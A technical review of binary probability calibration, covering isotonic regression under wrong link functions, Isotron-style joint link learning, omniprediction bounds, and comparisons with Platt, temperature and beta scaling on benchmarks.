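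The result changed when the models were fitted to patients with acute illnesses and tested on patients with chronic ones. The linear model predicted that 40% of the chronic patients would die, but only 10.4% did. After it was recalibrated on half of the chronic patients, its calibration curve on the other half lay close to the diagonal. The test still detected misfit among patients with the same score (p = 0.001), so a hospital that looked only at the calibration curve would have missed the problem. The test detected the same problem in the second model.

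### What the AUC implies about squared error

Because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, a good ranking should guarantee a low squared error after the fit. Menon and colleagues tried to make this precise. Their Proposition 2 concerns a training set in which a fraction π of the examples are positive and the score has an AUC of A. It gives this bound on the squared error on that set:

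½ √(π(1 − π)(1 − A))

The constant ½ in the bound is too small for isotonic regression. In the earlier calibration set of ten loans, half the loans defaulted and the AUC is 0.8, so the bound is 0.112, but the squared error after the fit is 0.133. The proof assumes that the worst case is a single group of positives scoring below a single group of negatives. Wrongly ordered pairs can produce a larger error if they lie in separate blocks, as they do here.

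The bound holds if √(2/3), about 0.82, replaces ½. To see this, let G(t) be the fraction of examples with a fitted value above t, and treat t as a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each block's value is the mean of its labels, so two identities hold:

squared error = −2 Cov(t, G)

π(1 − π)(1 − A′) = ½ Var(G)

Here A′ is the AUC of the fitted values. The square of a covariance is at most the product of the two variances, and the variance of t is 1/12. The squared error is therefore at most √(Var(G)/3), which equals √(2/3) × √(π(1 − π)(1 − A′)). Isotonic regression never lowers the AUC on the fitting data, so A′ is at least A, and replacing A′ with A never makes the bound smaller. For the ten loans, the corrected bound is 0.183.

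Even the corrected bound is of little use for judging the effect of a wrong link, because it covers only the data used for fitting and includes label noise. In the one-feature step example, the ranking is perfect and recalibration removes all the excess error, but label noise limits the AUC to 0.8. The bound is again 0.183, although none of the remaining error of 0.16 comes from the ranking.

Narasimhan and Agarwal, in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability*, gave a bound without this defect. They compare the score's AUC with the highest AUC that any score could reach. With unlimited calibration data, the best non-decreasing map satisfies

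excess squared error ≤ √(8π(1 − π) × (best AUC − A))

If the ranking is perfect, the bound is zero, so Menon's Proposition 1 follows as a special case. The bound also shows that a slightly wrong ranking causes only a limited error, but it is loose. In the six-input example, the AUC is 0.713 and the best possible is 0.771, so the bound is 0.34, about thirty times the actual remaining error of 0.011. For a finite calibration set, the bound has an extra term that stays above 1 until there are more than 200,000 examples. The theorem is useful mainly as proof that if a training method eventually learns the best ranking, applying isotonic regression to its scores on separate data eventually gives the true probabilities.

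They also tested how much new data this approach needs. They trained a linear ranking model on a third of a dataset and then discarded that data, as if a bank had bought a score without the records behind it. They used growing portions of the second third either to calibrate the ranking model or to train a new logistic regression, and tested both on the last third. Calibrating the old model worked better when there was little new data, both on 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not and on 3,279 web images labelled as advertisements or not. With more data, the new logistic regression did better, because the quality of the old ranking limits what calibration can achieve.

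### Experiments on wrong links

Menon and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on this question in 2012. In the first, they simulated data with two standard normal features and 1,000 training examples. The true probability was a on one side of a line and 1 − a on the other, with a between about 0.002 and 0.5. Exams also produce probabilities that never fall to 0, because a student who knows nothing still guesses some answers correctly. They measured the squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities.

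At both ends of the range of a, the methods performed about equally well. When a is near 0, a steep sigmoid is close to a step, and when a is 0.5, every input has the same probability. In between, logistic regression had a much larger error, and isotonic regression removed most of it. This agrees with Li and Duan's theorem, since the features are normal and the wrong link leaves the ranking intact in that case.

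They also proposed a method that trains for ranking from the start. For each pair of a positive and a negative training example, the loss is

log(1 + e^−(s₊ − s₋))

where s₊ and s₋ are the two scores. The loss is small when the positive example scores well above the negative one. A penalty keeps the weights small. After training, isotonic regression turns the scores into probabilities, with straight lines between the fitted points. The number of pairs is very large, but training on randomly chosen pairs usually converges quickly. They compared this with a method by D. Sculley that minimises a weighted sum of a ranking loss and an ordinary loss and needs no calibration step.

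They ran these methods on three real datasets:

- **GCAT** has 23,149 text documents and 47,236 features. Only some of the positive documents in the training set carried a label, and the model had to learn from these and a mixture of unlabelled ones.
- **The hospital data** has 8,668 examples and 10 features. The task is to predict errors in following up on microbiology results.
- **KDD Cup 98** is a fundraising dataset with about 95,000 people for training and 96,000 for testing. A charity has to decide who should get a letter, and the measure is profit on the test set.

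| Method | GCAT, squared error | Hospital, squared error | KDD Cup 98, profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.0550 | 0.0461 | $12,479 |
| Linear regression + isotonic | 0.0478 | 0.0465 | $13,143 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0579 | 0.0458 | $13,338 |
| Logistic regression + isotonic | 0.0423 | 0.0461 | $12,862 |
| Ranking and ordinary loss combined | 0.0557 | 0.0461 | $13,250 |
| Ranking loss + isotonic | 0.0419 | 0.0460 | $13,671 |

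On GCAT, isotonic regression cut the squared error of logistic regression by 27% because a sigmoid has the wrong shape for this task. The model first predicts whether a document carries a label, then divides by the share of positives that do. About a third of the positives in the training set were labeled, so even a document that is certainly positive has only about a one-in-three chance of a label. The true curve therefore levels off near 0.35, while a sigmoid always rises to 1. The AUC was 0.98, so the ranking was nearly perfect and most of the remaining error was in the curve.

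On the hospital data, isotonic regression made the squared error slightly worse. Menon and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from the ranking, not the link, and the AUC of about 0.71 supports this. Isotonic regression therefore had little error to correct, and its own estimation error outweighed the improvement. The squared error is low only because the event is rare, probably around 5% of cases.

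On KDD Cup 98, isotonic regression lowered the profit of logistic regression by $476 and raised that of linear regression by $664. The ranking loss gave the highest profit, $809 more than logistic regression with isotonic regression, but the two models had almost identical AUCs of 0.6162 and 0.6160. Much of these differences may be chance, because profit depends on the few people whose expected donation is close to the cost of a letter, and there was only one test set and no error bars.

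The ranking loss added little in any of the squared-error comparisons (0.0419 against 0.0423 on GCAT, 0.0460 against 0.0461 on the hospital data). One reason, which Menon and colleagues give, is that minimising log loss with the two classes weighted equally also limits the ranking error. They argue that a linear ranking model learns the best order whenever the true probability is an increasing function of a weighted sum, but the pairwise loss does not guarantee this. Minimising that loss amounts to logistic regression on the differences between inputs, which relies on the log-odds of η being linear in the features. This is true only if the sigmoid is the right link.

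Training for ranking does not solve the problem of a wrong link in the cases where ordinary logistic regression fails. In the six-input example, minimising the pairwise loss without a penalty gives (1, 0) a score of 0.1549 and (0, 0.13) a score of 0.1558, which is again the wrong order. With (0, 0.5) in place of (0, 0.13), the order is wrong by a wide margin. For normal features, the argument from Jensen's inequality also applies to pairs, and both the pairwise loss and the ordinary logistic loss rank inputs correctly.

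### Newer tests

Later experiments have mostly used other models, but they also examine whether the error lies in the curve or in the ranking. In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) compared calibration methods for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They used 30 public datasets and ten-fold cross-validation, with one fold kept for calibration. None of the methods, which included isotonic regression and Platt scaling, consistently improved the forests. The best group by Brier score consisted of three forests without a calibration step (one with default settings, one tuned and one with five times as many trees) and two methods specific to trees.

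The explanation separates calibration error from grouping loss. It includes a small example with known true probabilities, in which three trees divide the same inputs into coarser or finer groups. The figures below count the squared error for both classes, which doubles them.

| Tree | Calibration error | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.15 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | 0.29 | 0.12 |

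A perfect calibration map would remove the first column and leave the second. The fully grown tree would improve the most, but it would still have almost five times the excess error of the tree with one split. Choosing the right depth matters more than calibrating afterwards, which fits the result that a tuned forest often matched or beat the best calibration methods.

Online shops need both a good order for search results and accurate click probabilities. *MLPlatt* (2026) tested two approaches on data from the online marketplace Allegro. The first trains a model with a ranking loss and then calibrates it, though not with isotonic regression. The second trains with a weighted sum of a ranking loss and an ordinary loss, much like Sculley's method. The two approaches ranked results about equally well by NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, but the combined loss had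 a much higher calibration error. Some of the models trained with the combined loss had a higher AUC, so they separated clicks from non-clicks better and were mainly wrong in the curve that maps scores to probabilities. A calibration map can remove that kind of error, so the comparison would have been fairer if the combined models had also had a calibration step.

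## Learning the link function together with the model

Recalibrating a logistic regression replaces the sigmoid but keeps the weights, which were optimized for the sigmoid. Another curve may have different optimal weights. Several algorithms therefore learn the link during training and refit it each time the weights change.

### Why one recalibration may not be enough

A fitted logistic regression satisfies the feature-averaging condition, meaning that for each feature, the prediction errors multiplied by the feature's value average to zero. Recalibration can break this condition, as it does in the previous section's six-input example. In that example, only (1, 0), (10, 0) and their negatives have a non-zero first feature, and each negative contributes the same amount to the average as its original.

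| First feature × (true − predicted probability) | Logistic regression | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 × 0.261 = 0.261 | 1 × 0.1305 = 0.1305 |
| (10, 0) | 10 × (−0.0261) = −0.261 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| Average over all six inputs | 0 | 0.0435 |

Logistic regression is multiaccurate here but not calibrated, and after isotonic regression the predictions are calibrated but no longer multiaccurate.

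The broken condition also shows how to improve the weights. The average is 0.0435 for the first feature and −0.0057 for the second, so the first weight should rise and the second should fall. Adding these averages to the weights changes them from 0.156 and 1.202 to 0.199 and 1.197. The input (1, 0) now scores 0.199 and (0, 0.13) scores 0.156, so they are in the right order. A second isotonic fit then gives every input its true probability and removes the excess squared error of 0.011 left by the first fit.

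### Isotron

In 2009, Kalai and Sastry, in *The Isotron Algorithm*, built a training method from this alternation. The common practice was to train a linear classifier first and fit its link once at the end. Isotron starts with every weight at zero and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the score of every training example from the current weights, and run PAV on the scores and labels. The fitted curve uₜ is the current link.
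2. For each feature, average (label − prediction) × feature value over the m training examples, and add the result to the feature's weight.

In symbols, the second step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/m) Σ (yᵢ − uₜ(wₜ·xᵢ)) xᵢ

A gradient step on log loss has the same form, with the sigmoid in place of uₜ. If the weights stop changing, the averages in step 2 are all zero, so the model is multiaccurate on the training data. The PAV fit also makes it calibrated there.

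With unlimited data, Isotron needs only one update on the six-input example. All scores start at zero, so PAV predicts 0.5 for every input. The update then sets the weights to 1.1 and 0.0017. These weights rank the inputs correctly, so the next PAV fit is exact. The first update always follows the covariance between each feature and the label, which does not always give the right order, so other data can take many rounds.

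Kalai and Sastry first prove a guarantee for labels without noise, where each label equals u(w·x) for some true weights w and a non-decreasing link u. If the inputs and the true weight vector have length at most 1 and the link has slope at most G, the squared errors of all rounds sum to at most G². With G = 2, for example, at least one of the first 400 rounds has a squared error of 0.01 or less.

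The proof bounds S, the total error so far, by tracking the weights wₜ. Each round with error e raises w·wₜ by at least e/G and the squared length of wₜ by at most e. So w·wₜ is at least S/G, and the length of wₜ is at most √S. Because w has length at most 1, w·wₜ cannot exceed the length of wₜ. Therefore S/G ≤ √S, which gives S ≤ G².

The lower bound of e/G depends on the calibration of the PAV fit. Within a block, the differences between the labels and the fitted value add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from all the true scores in the block does not change the sum of each difference times its true score. We can choose the constant to be the true score at which u equals the fitted value. Since u has slope at most G, an example whose label is r above the fitted value has a true score at least r/G above the constant, so it contributes at least r²/G to the sum. The same bound holds for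 an example whose label is r below the fitted value.

For real labels, which are 0 or 1 rather than probabilities, Kalai and Sastry assume that a single-index model is true, meaning that η(x) = u(w·x), and their proof draws a new training set for every round. With G = 1 and a target excess squared error of 0.01, the theorem requires 1,600 rounds of more than six billion examples each, or about ten trillion examples. Kalai and Sastry did not try to optimise the analysis, and they expected the original algorithm, which reuses its data, to work better in practice.

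### Limiting the slope of the link

Kakade and colleagues attribute the need for new data to the jumps in a PAV fit, which can be arbitrarily steep. Their algorithm, L-Isotron, fits a non-decreasing curve with slope at most 1. If sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are neighbouring scores, the fitted values must satisfy

gᵢ ≤ gᵢ₊₁ ≤ gᵢ + (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ)

The weight update stays the same, but every round can now use the same training set. The slope limit doesn't rule out any true link that has a maximum slope, because a longer weight vector can make up for a flatter curve. The theory doesn't cover a true link that jumps, like the step from 0.2 to 0.8 in the earlier example.

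They also study GLM-tron, which uses the same weight update with a link that the user fixes in advance. With the sigmoid, GLM-tron is gradient descent on log loss, so it is a way of fitting an ordinary logistic regression. Comparing the two algorithms shows the price of not knowing the link. Suppose that the single-index model is true, the features number d, and the true weights have length at most W. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess squared error after training on m examples is of order

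- W / m^(1/2) for GLM-tron with the true link
- (dW² / m)^(1/3) or (W² / m)^(1/4), whichever is smaller, for L-Isotron

Halving the error therefore takes about four times the data if the link is known, and eight or sixteen times if it is not. Both guarantees apply to the best round, which may not be the last, so the user has to choose a round using held-out data.

### Tests against logistic regression

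Nock and Menon (2020), in *Supervised Learning*, object that L-Isotron can fit values outside the range from 0 to 1 and isn't guaranteed to improve from one round to the next. Their algorithm, BregmanTron, changes both steps of L-Isotron. It updates the weights with a gradient step on the current link's matching loss, using an adjustable step size. It also requires the new link to stay close to the previous round's predictions and keep its slope between a lower and an upper limit, so the link changes gradually.

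Each round provably lowers the training loss as long as the link changes little and the feature-averaging condition is still far from satisfied. The proof assumes nothing about how the labels are generated. But the matching loss changes with the link, so the loss being lowered differs from round to round. The theorem also does not bound the squared error.

Walder and Nock (2020), in *All your loss are belong to Bayes*, put a probability distribution over links. Their model is

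η(x) = sigmoid(ν(w·x)), where ν(s) = ν₀ + ∫ h(t)² dt, taken from 0 to s

The function h is random and smooth (a Gaussian process). Its square is never negative, so ν never decreases. Before training, the average ν is a straight line with slope 1, so the model starts as ordinary logistic regression. Training alternates between estimating which functions ν fit the labels, given the weights, and choosing the weights that fit best on average over those functions. Predictions also average over the plausible links.

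The table gives the published test results in per cent. The digit task is to tell handwritten 0s from 8s, and the clothing task is to tell the odd-numbered classes from the even-numbered ones in a set of clothing images.

| Method | Synthetic data | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.2 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| GLM-tron with sigmoid | 92.2 | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| L-Isotron | 91.6 | 94.6 | 90.7 |
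| BregmanTron | 92.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Bayesian link learning | – | 99.9 | 99.2 |

Both papers label these numbers as AUC, but the synthetic column is probably accuracy, because its two classes are normal distributions for which the best possible AUC is 97.7% and the best possible accuracy is 92.1%. The sigmoid is exactly the right link for those data, so BregmanTron's lead of 0.1 points there must be due to chance.

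L-Isotron did much worse than logistic regression on the images, and BregmanTron came close without beating it. The Bayesian method cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs on the clothing images from 1.5% to 0.8%. A non-decreasing map cannot reverse the order of two scores, so refitting the link after training could hardly have achieved this, and the gain must come from better weights. A version that allowed ν to decrease reached an AUC of 99.1%, so most of the gain came from the flexible curve and little from forcing it to increase. AUC does not measure calibration, so these tests do not show whether the learned links give better probabilities than logistic regression followed by isotonic regression.

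Nock and Menon also tested BregmanTron's learned loss on a related task. They trained BregmanTron to separate T-shirts from shirts, then used the learned loss to train a classifier to separate pullovers from coats. The classifier's AUC was 0.879, compared with 0.877 for logistic regression. *LEGENDRETRON* (Lam, Walder and colleagues, 2023) extended joint learning to more than two classes.

### When no single-index model is true

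In most applications the true probability does not depend only on a single weighted sum, so the goal is to do nearly as well as the best single-index model. Let opt be the lowest squared error, including label noise, that any such model achieves with a weight vector of length at most B.

If the link f is known and its slope lies between α and β everywhere, minimising its matching loss over these weights gives a squared error of at most (β/α) × opt, where opt covers only models with that link. Gollakota and colleagues prove this by comparing the two losses example by example. Take an example with label y and score s, so that the prediction is p = f(s), and let s′ be the score at which f equals y. The matching loss exceeds its smallest value for this label by the area between the curve f and the level y from s′ to s. Over this stretch f moves from y to p with slope between α and β, so

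(p − y)² / (2β) ≤ excess matching loss ≤ (p − y)² / (2α)

The squared error of the fitted model is therefore at most 2β times its average excess matching loss. That excess is no larger than the excess for the weights with the lowest squared error, and their excess is at most opt/(2α). Together, these bounds limit the fitted model's squared error to β/α times opt, which is twice opt for a link with slopes between 0.5 and 1. The sigmoid's slope has no positive lower limit, so logistic regression needs the separate bound from the earlier section on misspecified links.

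The argument requires the predictor to have a low matching loss for the best link. If the best link is unknown, the predictor needs a low matching loss for every link.

### Omniprediction

An omnipredictor is a single predictor, trained before the loss is chosen, that does nearly as well as the best competitor for every loss in a family. Here the family is the matching losses of increasing links, and the competitors are weighted sums of the features. For a given link f, each predicted probability p becomes the score s = f⁻¹(p). The expected matching loss of these scores must be at most ε above that of the best weighted sum for f.

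Isotonic regression has a related property, since it minimises every proper loss among non-decreasing maps of one given score. Omniprediction is more demanding because the predictor is also compared with every other choice of weights. With a single feature there is little difference. Hu and colleagues show that PAV alone then gives an omnipredictor among non-decreasing functions of the feature, using about 1/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

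With several features, calibrated multiaccuracy (calibration plus the feature-averaging condition) is enough, as *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* showed. The reason fits in a few lines. The matching loss ℓ is convex in the score, and its derivative at s is p − y, so for any weights w

ℓ(w·x, y) − ℓ(s, y) ≥ (p − y)(w·x − s)

The term with w·x averages to zero over all inputs because the predictor is multiaccurate, and the term with s does too because s depends only on p and the predictor is calibrated. So no weighted sum has a lower expected loss than the predictor, whatever the link function.

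### Squared error with an unknown link

Gollakota and colleagues combine the two results. An omnipredictor has a low matching loss for the best link without knowing that link, so the bound with factor β/α applies to it. The best link f may have flat stretches, where α is 0 and the bound is infinite. They therefore replace f in the comparison with a slightly steeper link, f(t) + ct. For features of moderate size and a link with slope at most 1, choosing c = √opt / B changes the best model's predictions by at most opt in average squared distance. The lowest slope is then √opt / B, so (β/α) × opt is of order B√opt.

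This bound is weak when labels are noisy. In the step example, every true probability is 0.2 or 0.8, so label noise alone contributes 0.16 to the squared error. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, but predicting 0.5 for everybody gives a squared error of only 0.25. Even a bound of twice opt would give 0.32, which is still above 0.25. Bounds that multiply opt are informative only if some single-index model predicts the labels almost perfectly, which a bank cannot expect for loan defaults.

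*Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) replaces B√opt with C × opt, where the constant C does not depend on the number of features, the slope of the link or the length of the weights. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but requires standard normal features. A few months earlier, *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) had achieved such a constant for a known link.

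Isotron's usual update can point in the wrong direction when the labels fit no single-index model. Wang and colleagues instead group inputs with similar scores and, within each group, average the label times the part of the features that does not affect the score. If the weights are right and the single-index model is true, these averages are zero. Otherwise they point towards the missing direction, and the algorithm turns the weights that way. By Li and Duan's theorem, ordinary logistic regression already finds the right direction when the features are normally distributed and a single-index model is true, so the new algorithm is mainly useful for labels that depart from such a model.

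| Link | Features | Squared error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Known, slope between α and β | Any distribution | (β/α) × opt |
| Unknown, slope at most 1 (Gollakota and colleagues) | Bounded average square in every direction | order of B√opt |
| Unknown, limited slope (Wang and colleagues) | Standard normal | C × opt |

These bounds are not simply opt because of known hardness results. Kakade and colleagues note that without a true single-index model, the problem is at least as hard as learning parities with noise, for which no efficient algorithm is known. In that problem, each label records whether a hidden subset of yes/no features contains an odd number of yeses, and some labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues cite results that rule out a factor of 1 for efficient algorithms even when the features are normally distributed, and any constant factor without strong assumptions on the features.

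Gollakota and colleagues also show that their bound has to depend on B. They adapt a construction with two populations that have the same features. In one, the labels are random, and in the other, a sigmoid model with a long weight vector predicts them almost perfectly. No efficient algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages can tell the two populations apart. An algorithm with a bound that depended on opt alone could, so no efficient algorithm of this kind can achieve such a bound. All these results concern the worst possible data, and Isotron may do much better on an ordinary dataset.

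### From many models to one

Omniprediction avoids this hardness by changing the goal. The omnipredictor has to compete with the best sigmoid model on log loss, the sigmoid's matching loss, but not on squared error. Its guarantee adds ε to the best loss instead of multiplying that loss by a factor, so the guarantee remains meaningful when labels are noisy.

The first construction needed at least 1/ε¹⁰ examples, or ten billion for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Hu and colleagues reduced this to about 1/ε⁴, or ten thousand, and to about 1/ε² when the slopes of the links have a positive lower limit. They run Isotron with a slope limit for about 1/ε² rounds and keep the model from every round. Once someone chooses a loss, they convert each model's probability into a score for that loss and average the scores. Averaging is necessary because their proof bounds the mean error over all rounds, and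 the model from any single round may do badly against some competitor. They also found a way to fit a slope-limited curve to n examples in time of order n log² n, compared with about n² for earlier methods.

Calibrated multiaccuracy is a slow way to reach omniprediction. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves that no method can achieve calibrated multiaccuracy from n examples with an error below the order of n^(−2/5), whereas methods based on a two-player game reach omniprediction at a rate of n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. With a million examples, these rates are 0.004 and 0.001. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) gets near-optimal rates by keeping multiaccuracy but replacing calibration with a weaker condition called proper calibration. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) treats the online version, in which examples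 arrive one at a time.

For ε = 0.1, Hu and colleagues' method outputs about 100 single-index models, so it loses the simplicity of one score and one curve. They asked whether a single model could be enough. In November 2026, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues proved in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* that it can. For bounded features and any distribution of labels, there is one weight vector of length at most B and one non-decreasing link that together match or beat the best weighted sum on every matching loss in the family, with ε = 0. The family can contain all links up to any fixed slope.

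The proof uses a map that applies one round of Isotron to a weight vector. The map fits the best slope-limited link, applies the usual weight update, and shortens the result to length B if it is longer. It is continuous, because the slope limit prevents the fitted curve from jumping when two scores change places. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one weight vector of length at most B unchanged. An argument like the one for calibrated multiaccuracy then shows that no weighted sum does better than this vector with its fitted link.

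The theorem does not show that repeated rounds of Isotron reach this point. For finite data, Bateni and colleagues search a large grid of weight vectors. This search needs only about 1/ε² examples, regardless of the number of features, but they do not show that it runs in polynomial time. The 1/ε² rate requires smooth losses, which excludes log loss. A version that covers log loss needs about 1/ε⁴ examples.

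The single model may be miscalibrated, because the slope limit can keep the link from rising as steeply as the true frequency. Isotonic regression on separate data can correct this, and with enough calibration data the recalibrated model still matches the best weighted sum for every loss in the family. This is because the model's link is a non-decreasing function of its score, and the isotonic fit does at least as well as any such function on every proper loss. The result does not extend to ordinary logistic regression, whose weights are guaranteed only for log loss.

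## Isotonic regression compared with other calibration methods

Most alternatives to isotonic regression fit a curve of a fixed form with one to three parameters. They need much less calibration data, but if the form is wrong, more data does not remove the error. The link function can therefore be wrong at the calibration step as well as in the original classifier.

### Maps that assume a shape

A model's predicted probability p has log-odds s = log(p / (1 − p)). Four common calibration maps apply the logistic sigmoid f to a simple function of s or p, using the parameters that minimise log loss on the calibration set.

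| Map | Formula | Exact if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | f(αs) | the two classes are equally common, and their scores are normal with equal variances and opposite means |
| Platt scaling | f(αs + β) | scores in each class are normal with equal variances |
| Quadratic scaling | f(γs² + αs + β) | scores in each class are normal with any variances |
| Beta calibration | f(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c) | predicted probabilities in each class follow beta distributions |

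The third column follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the base rate, and let d₁ and d₀ be the densities of the score among positives and negatives. The true log-odds at a score s are

log(π / (1 − π)) + log(d₁(s) / d₀(s))

If both densities are normal with means m₁ and m₀ and the same variance v, the log of their ratio is linear in s with slope α = (m₁ − m₀) / v, which gives Platt scaling. If the variances v₁ and v₀ differ, the log ratio also has an s² term with coefficient γ = ½(1/v₀ − 1/v₁), which is why Berta and colleagues add a quadratic term. The logarithm of a beta density is a weighted sum of log p and log(1 − p) plus a constant, so the log ratio of two beta densities has the form a log p − b log(1 − p) + c, the formula for beta calibration. When a = b, this reduces to Platt scaling on the log-odds of p.

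Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by one number, the temperature T = 1/α. With T = 2, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A prediction of 0.5 stays the same at any temperature, so temperature scaling can correct over-confidence but not predictions that are all too high.

Beta calibration requires a and b to be non-negative, so its curve never falls, whereas quadratic scaling can fit a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose the classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and variance 1 for the positives and mean −1 and variance 4 for the negatives. The true probability rises to 0.80 at a score of 1.67, then drops to 0.34 at a score of 4, because the negatives are more spread out and so more common at extreme scores. Quadratic scaling can fit this curve exactly, but isotonic regression would assign a single probability to all the scores on the falling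 side.

### A sigmoid on the wrong input

Platt scaling dates from 1999, when John Platt applied it to the outputs of support vector machines, which can be any real number. Other classifiers often supply only probabilities, and some software applies the sigmoid to those directly:

f(αp + β)

Fitting f(αp + β) to a model's probabilities p uses the wrong link even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Each of the four maps above can leave such a model's predictions unchanged (Platt scaling does so with α = 1 and β = 0), but no choice of α and β makes f(αp + β) equal to p for every p. If the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fit with the lowest log loss is f(5.2(p − 0.5)), which changes 0.01 to 0.07, 0.25 to 0.21, 0.75 to 0.79 and 0.99 to 0.93. Even with unlimited data, this fit adds 0.0009 to the model's squared error.

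Applying Platt scaling to probabilities instead of log-odds does more damage when the model is confident. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.9999 have log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2, but as probabilities they differ by only 0.01, so the sigmoid maps them to almost the same value. On the image classifiers in *CalArena*, Platt scaling lowered the squared error by 0.034 when applied to log-odds and by 0.011 when applied to probabilities.

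### What flexibility costs

When the true map is known, as it is for the earlier calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, we can calculate each method's average excess squared error. For a parametric map of the right shape with k parameters, fitted on n examples, it is at most about k/(4n). For isotonic regression, classical large-sample theory gives about 0.19 × n^(−2/3). Histogram binning replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency of positives there. With ten equal bins, ignoring differences within a bin adds 0.0008 to the error however large n is, and estimating the ten frequencies adds about 1.7/n.

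| Calibration examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on log-odds (at most) | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.006 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.009 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| Ten equal bins | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |

These figures are approximate, especially those for 100 examples. Isotonic regression never matches Platt scaling on log-odds, which has exactly the right shape here. It starts to outperform the misapplied sigmoid at between 2,000 and 3,000 examples.

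The comparison reverses for a logistic regression with a wrong link. In the earlier example with one normal feature, the true probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and the fitted model has an excess squared error of 0.0247. Logistic regression has already chosen the slope and intercept with the lowest log loss. Platt scaling refits the same two parameters, so with unlimited data it keeps α = 1 and β = 0. The two classes mirror each other in this example, so quadratic scaling sets γ = 0 and beta calibration sets a = b, and both leave the curve unchanged. None of the four parametric maps reduces the error. Isotonic regression cuts it to about 0.014 with 100 calibration examples and 0.002 with 1,000, and it breaks even at roughly 50.

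Temperature scaling can, however, correct over-confidence from too little training data. In the earlier example based on Bai and colleagues' formula, a prediction of 0.90 should have been 0.83. The same formula corrects 0.75 to 0.69. Temperature scaling with T = 1.39 gives both corrected values to two decimals. A single parameter is enough because the error is close to a uniform stretching of the scores.

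Shaker and Hüllermeier ran simulations with random forests, drawing two classes from normal distributions and gradually moving them apart. With two features and heavily overlapping classes, a default forest's probabilities were too extreme, and every calibration method improved them. Limiting the forest's complexity also helped. The benefit shrank as they added features, because the trees became more diverse and their average less extreme.

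### Benchmarks from 2005 to 2026

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), using ten kinds of classifier on eight binary problems. Boosted trees and support vector machines pushed predictions away from 0 and 1, which gave a sigmoid-shaped reliability diagram, while naive Bayes pushed them towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling worked best on the sigmoid-shaped distortion. Isotonic regression could correct any increasing distortion but overfitted small calibration sets. With about 1,000 or more calibration examples, it matched or beat Platt scaling. Boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after calibration.

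Their result also explains why applying a sigmoid to probabilities once looked reasonable. Their boosted trees squeezed predictions into the middle of the range, and a sigmoid stretches them out again. Many newer models already give probabilities close to the true ones, so the same stretch distorts them.

*CalArena*, released in May 2026, covers many more models. Its binary part has three benchmarks:

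- 832 experiments with eight common models, such as logistic regression and boosted trees, on 104 tabular datasets
- 314 experiments with eleven newer models on 30 tabular datasets, including networks pre-trained on many other tables
- 13 experiments with image classifiers, on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, and photographs of animals and vehicles

In each experiment, Berta and colleagues fit 19 calibration methods to the same classifier's predictions on validation data and score them on test data. Their main measure is post-hoc improvement, the test loss before calibration minus the test loss after it. It increases when a method lowers calibration error and decreases when a method raises refinement error.

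They also compute a win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats in an experiment, averaged over experiments. The uncalibrated model counts as one of the methods. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration had the highest win rates across the three benchmarks. Spline calibration, which assumes no formula for the calibration curve but penalises sharp bends in it, came fourth.

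The table gives the average improvements, multiplied by 100. The last column shows ECE, estimated with 15 bins, for the common tabular models.

| Method | Squared error, common tabular | Squared error, newer tabular | Squared error, images | ECE, common tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 0.92 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 0.97 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 0.75 |
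| Spline calibration | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 | 1.03 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| Centered isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 | 1.10 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 | 1.41 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Ten bins of equal size | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | 2.44 |

On the tabular data, the gains are small and uncertain. The best average gain for the common models is 0.36, with a margin of error of ±0.39 because the gain varies so much between datasets. Among these models, the uncalibrated versions won about half of their comparisons and the best method won about 60%, so no method reliably beat leaving the model alone. On the newer tabular models, quadratic, beta and spline calibration all had win rates above 70%. Calibration helped most clearly on the image classifiers, where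 the uncalibrated models won fewer than 20% of their comparisons, but that benchmark has only three datasets.

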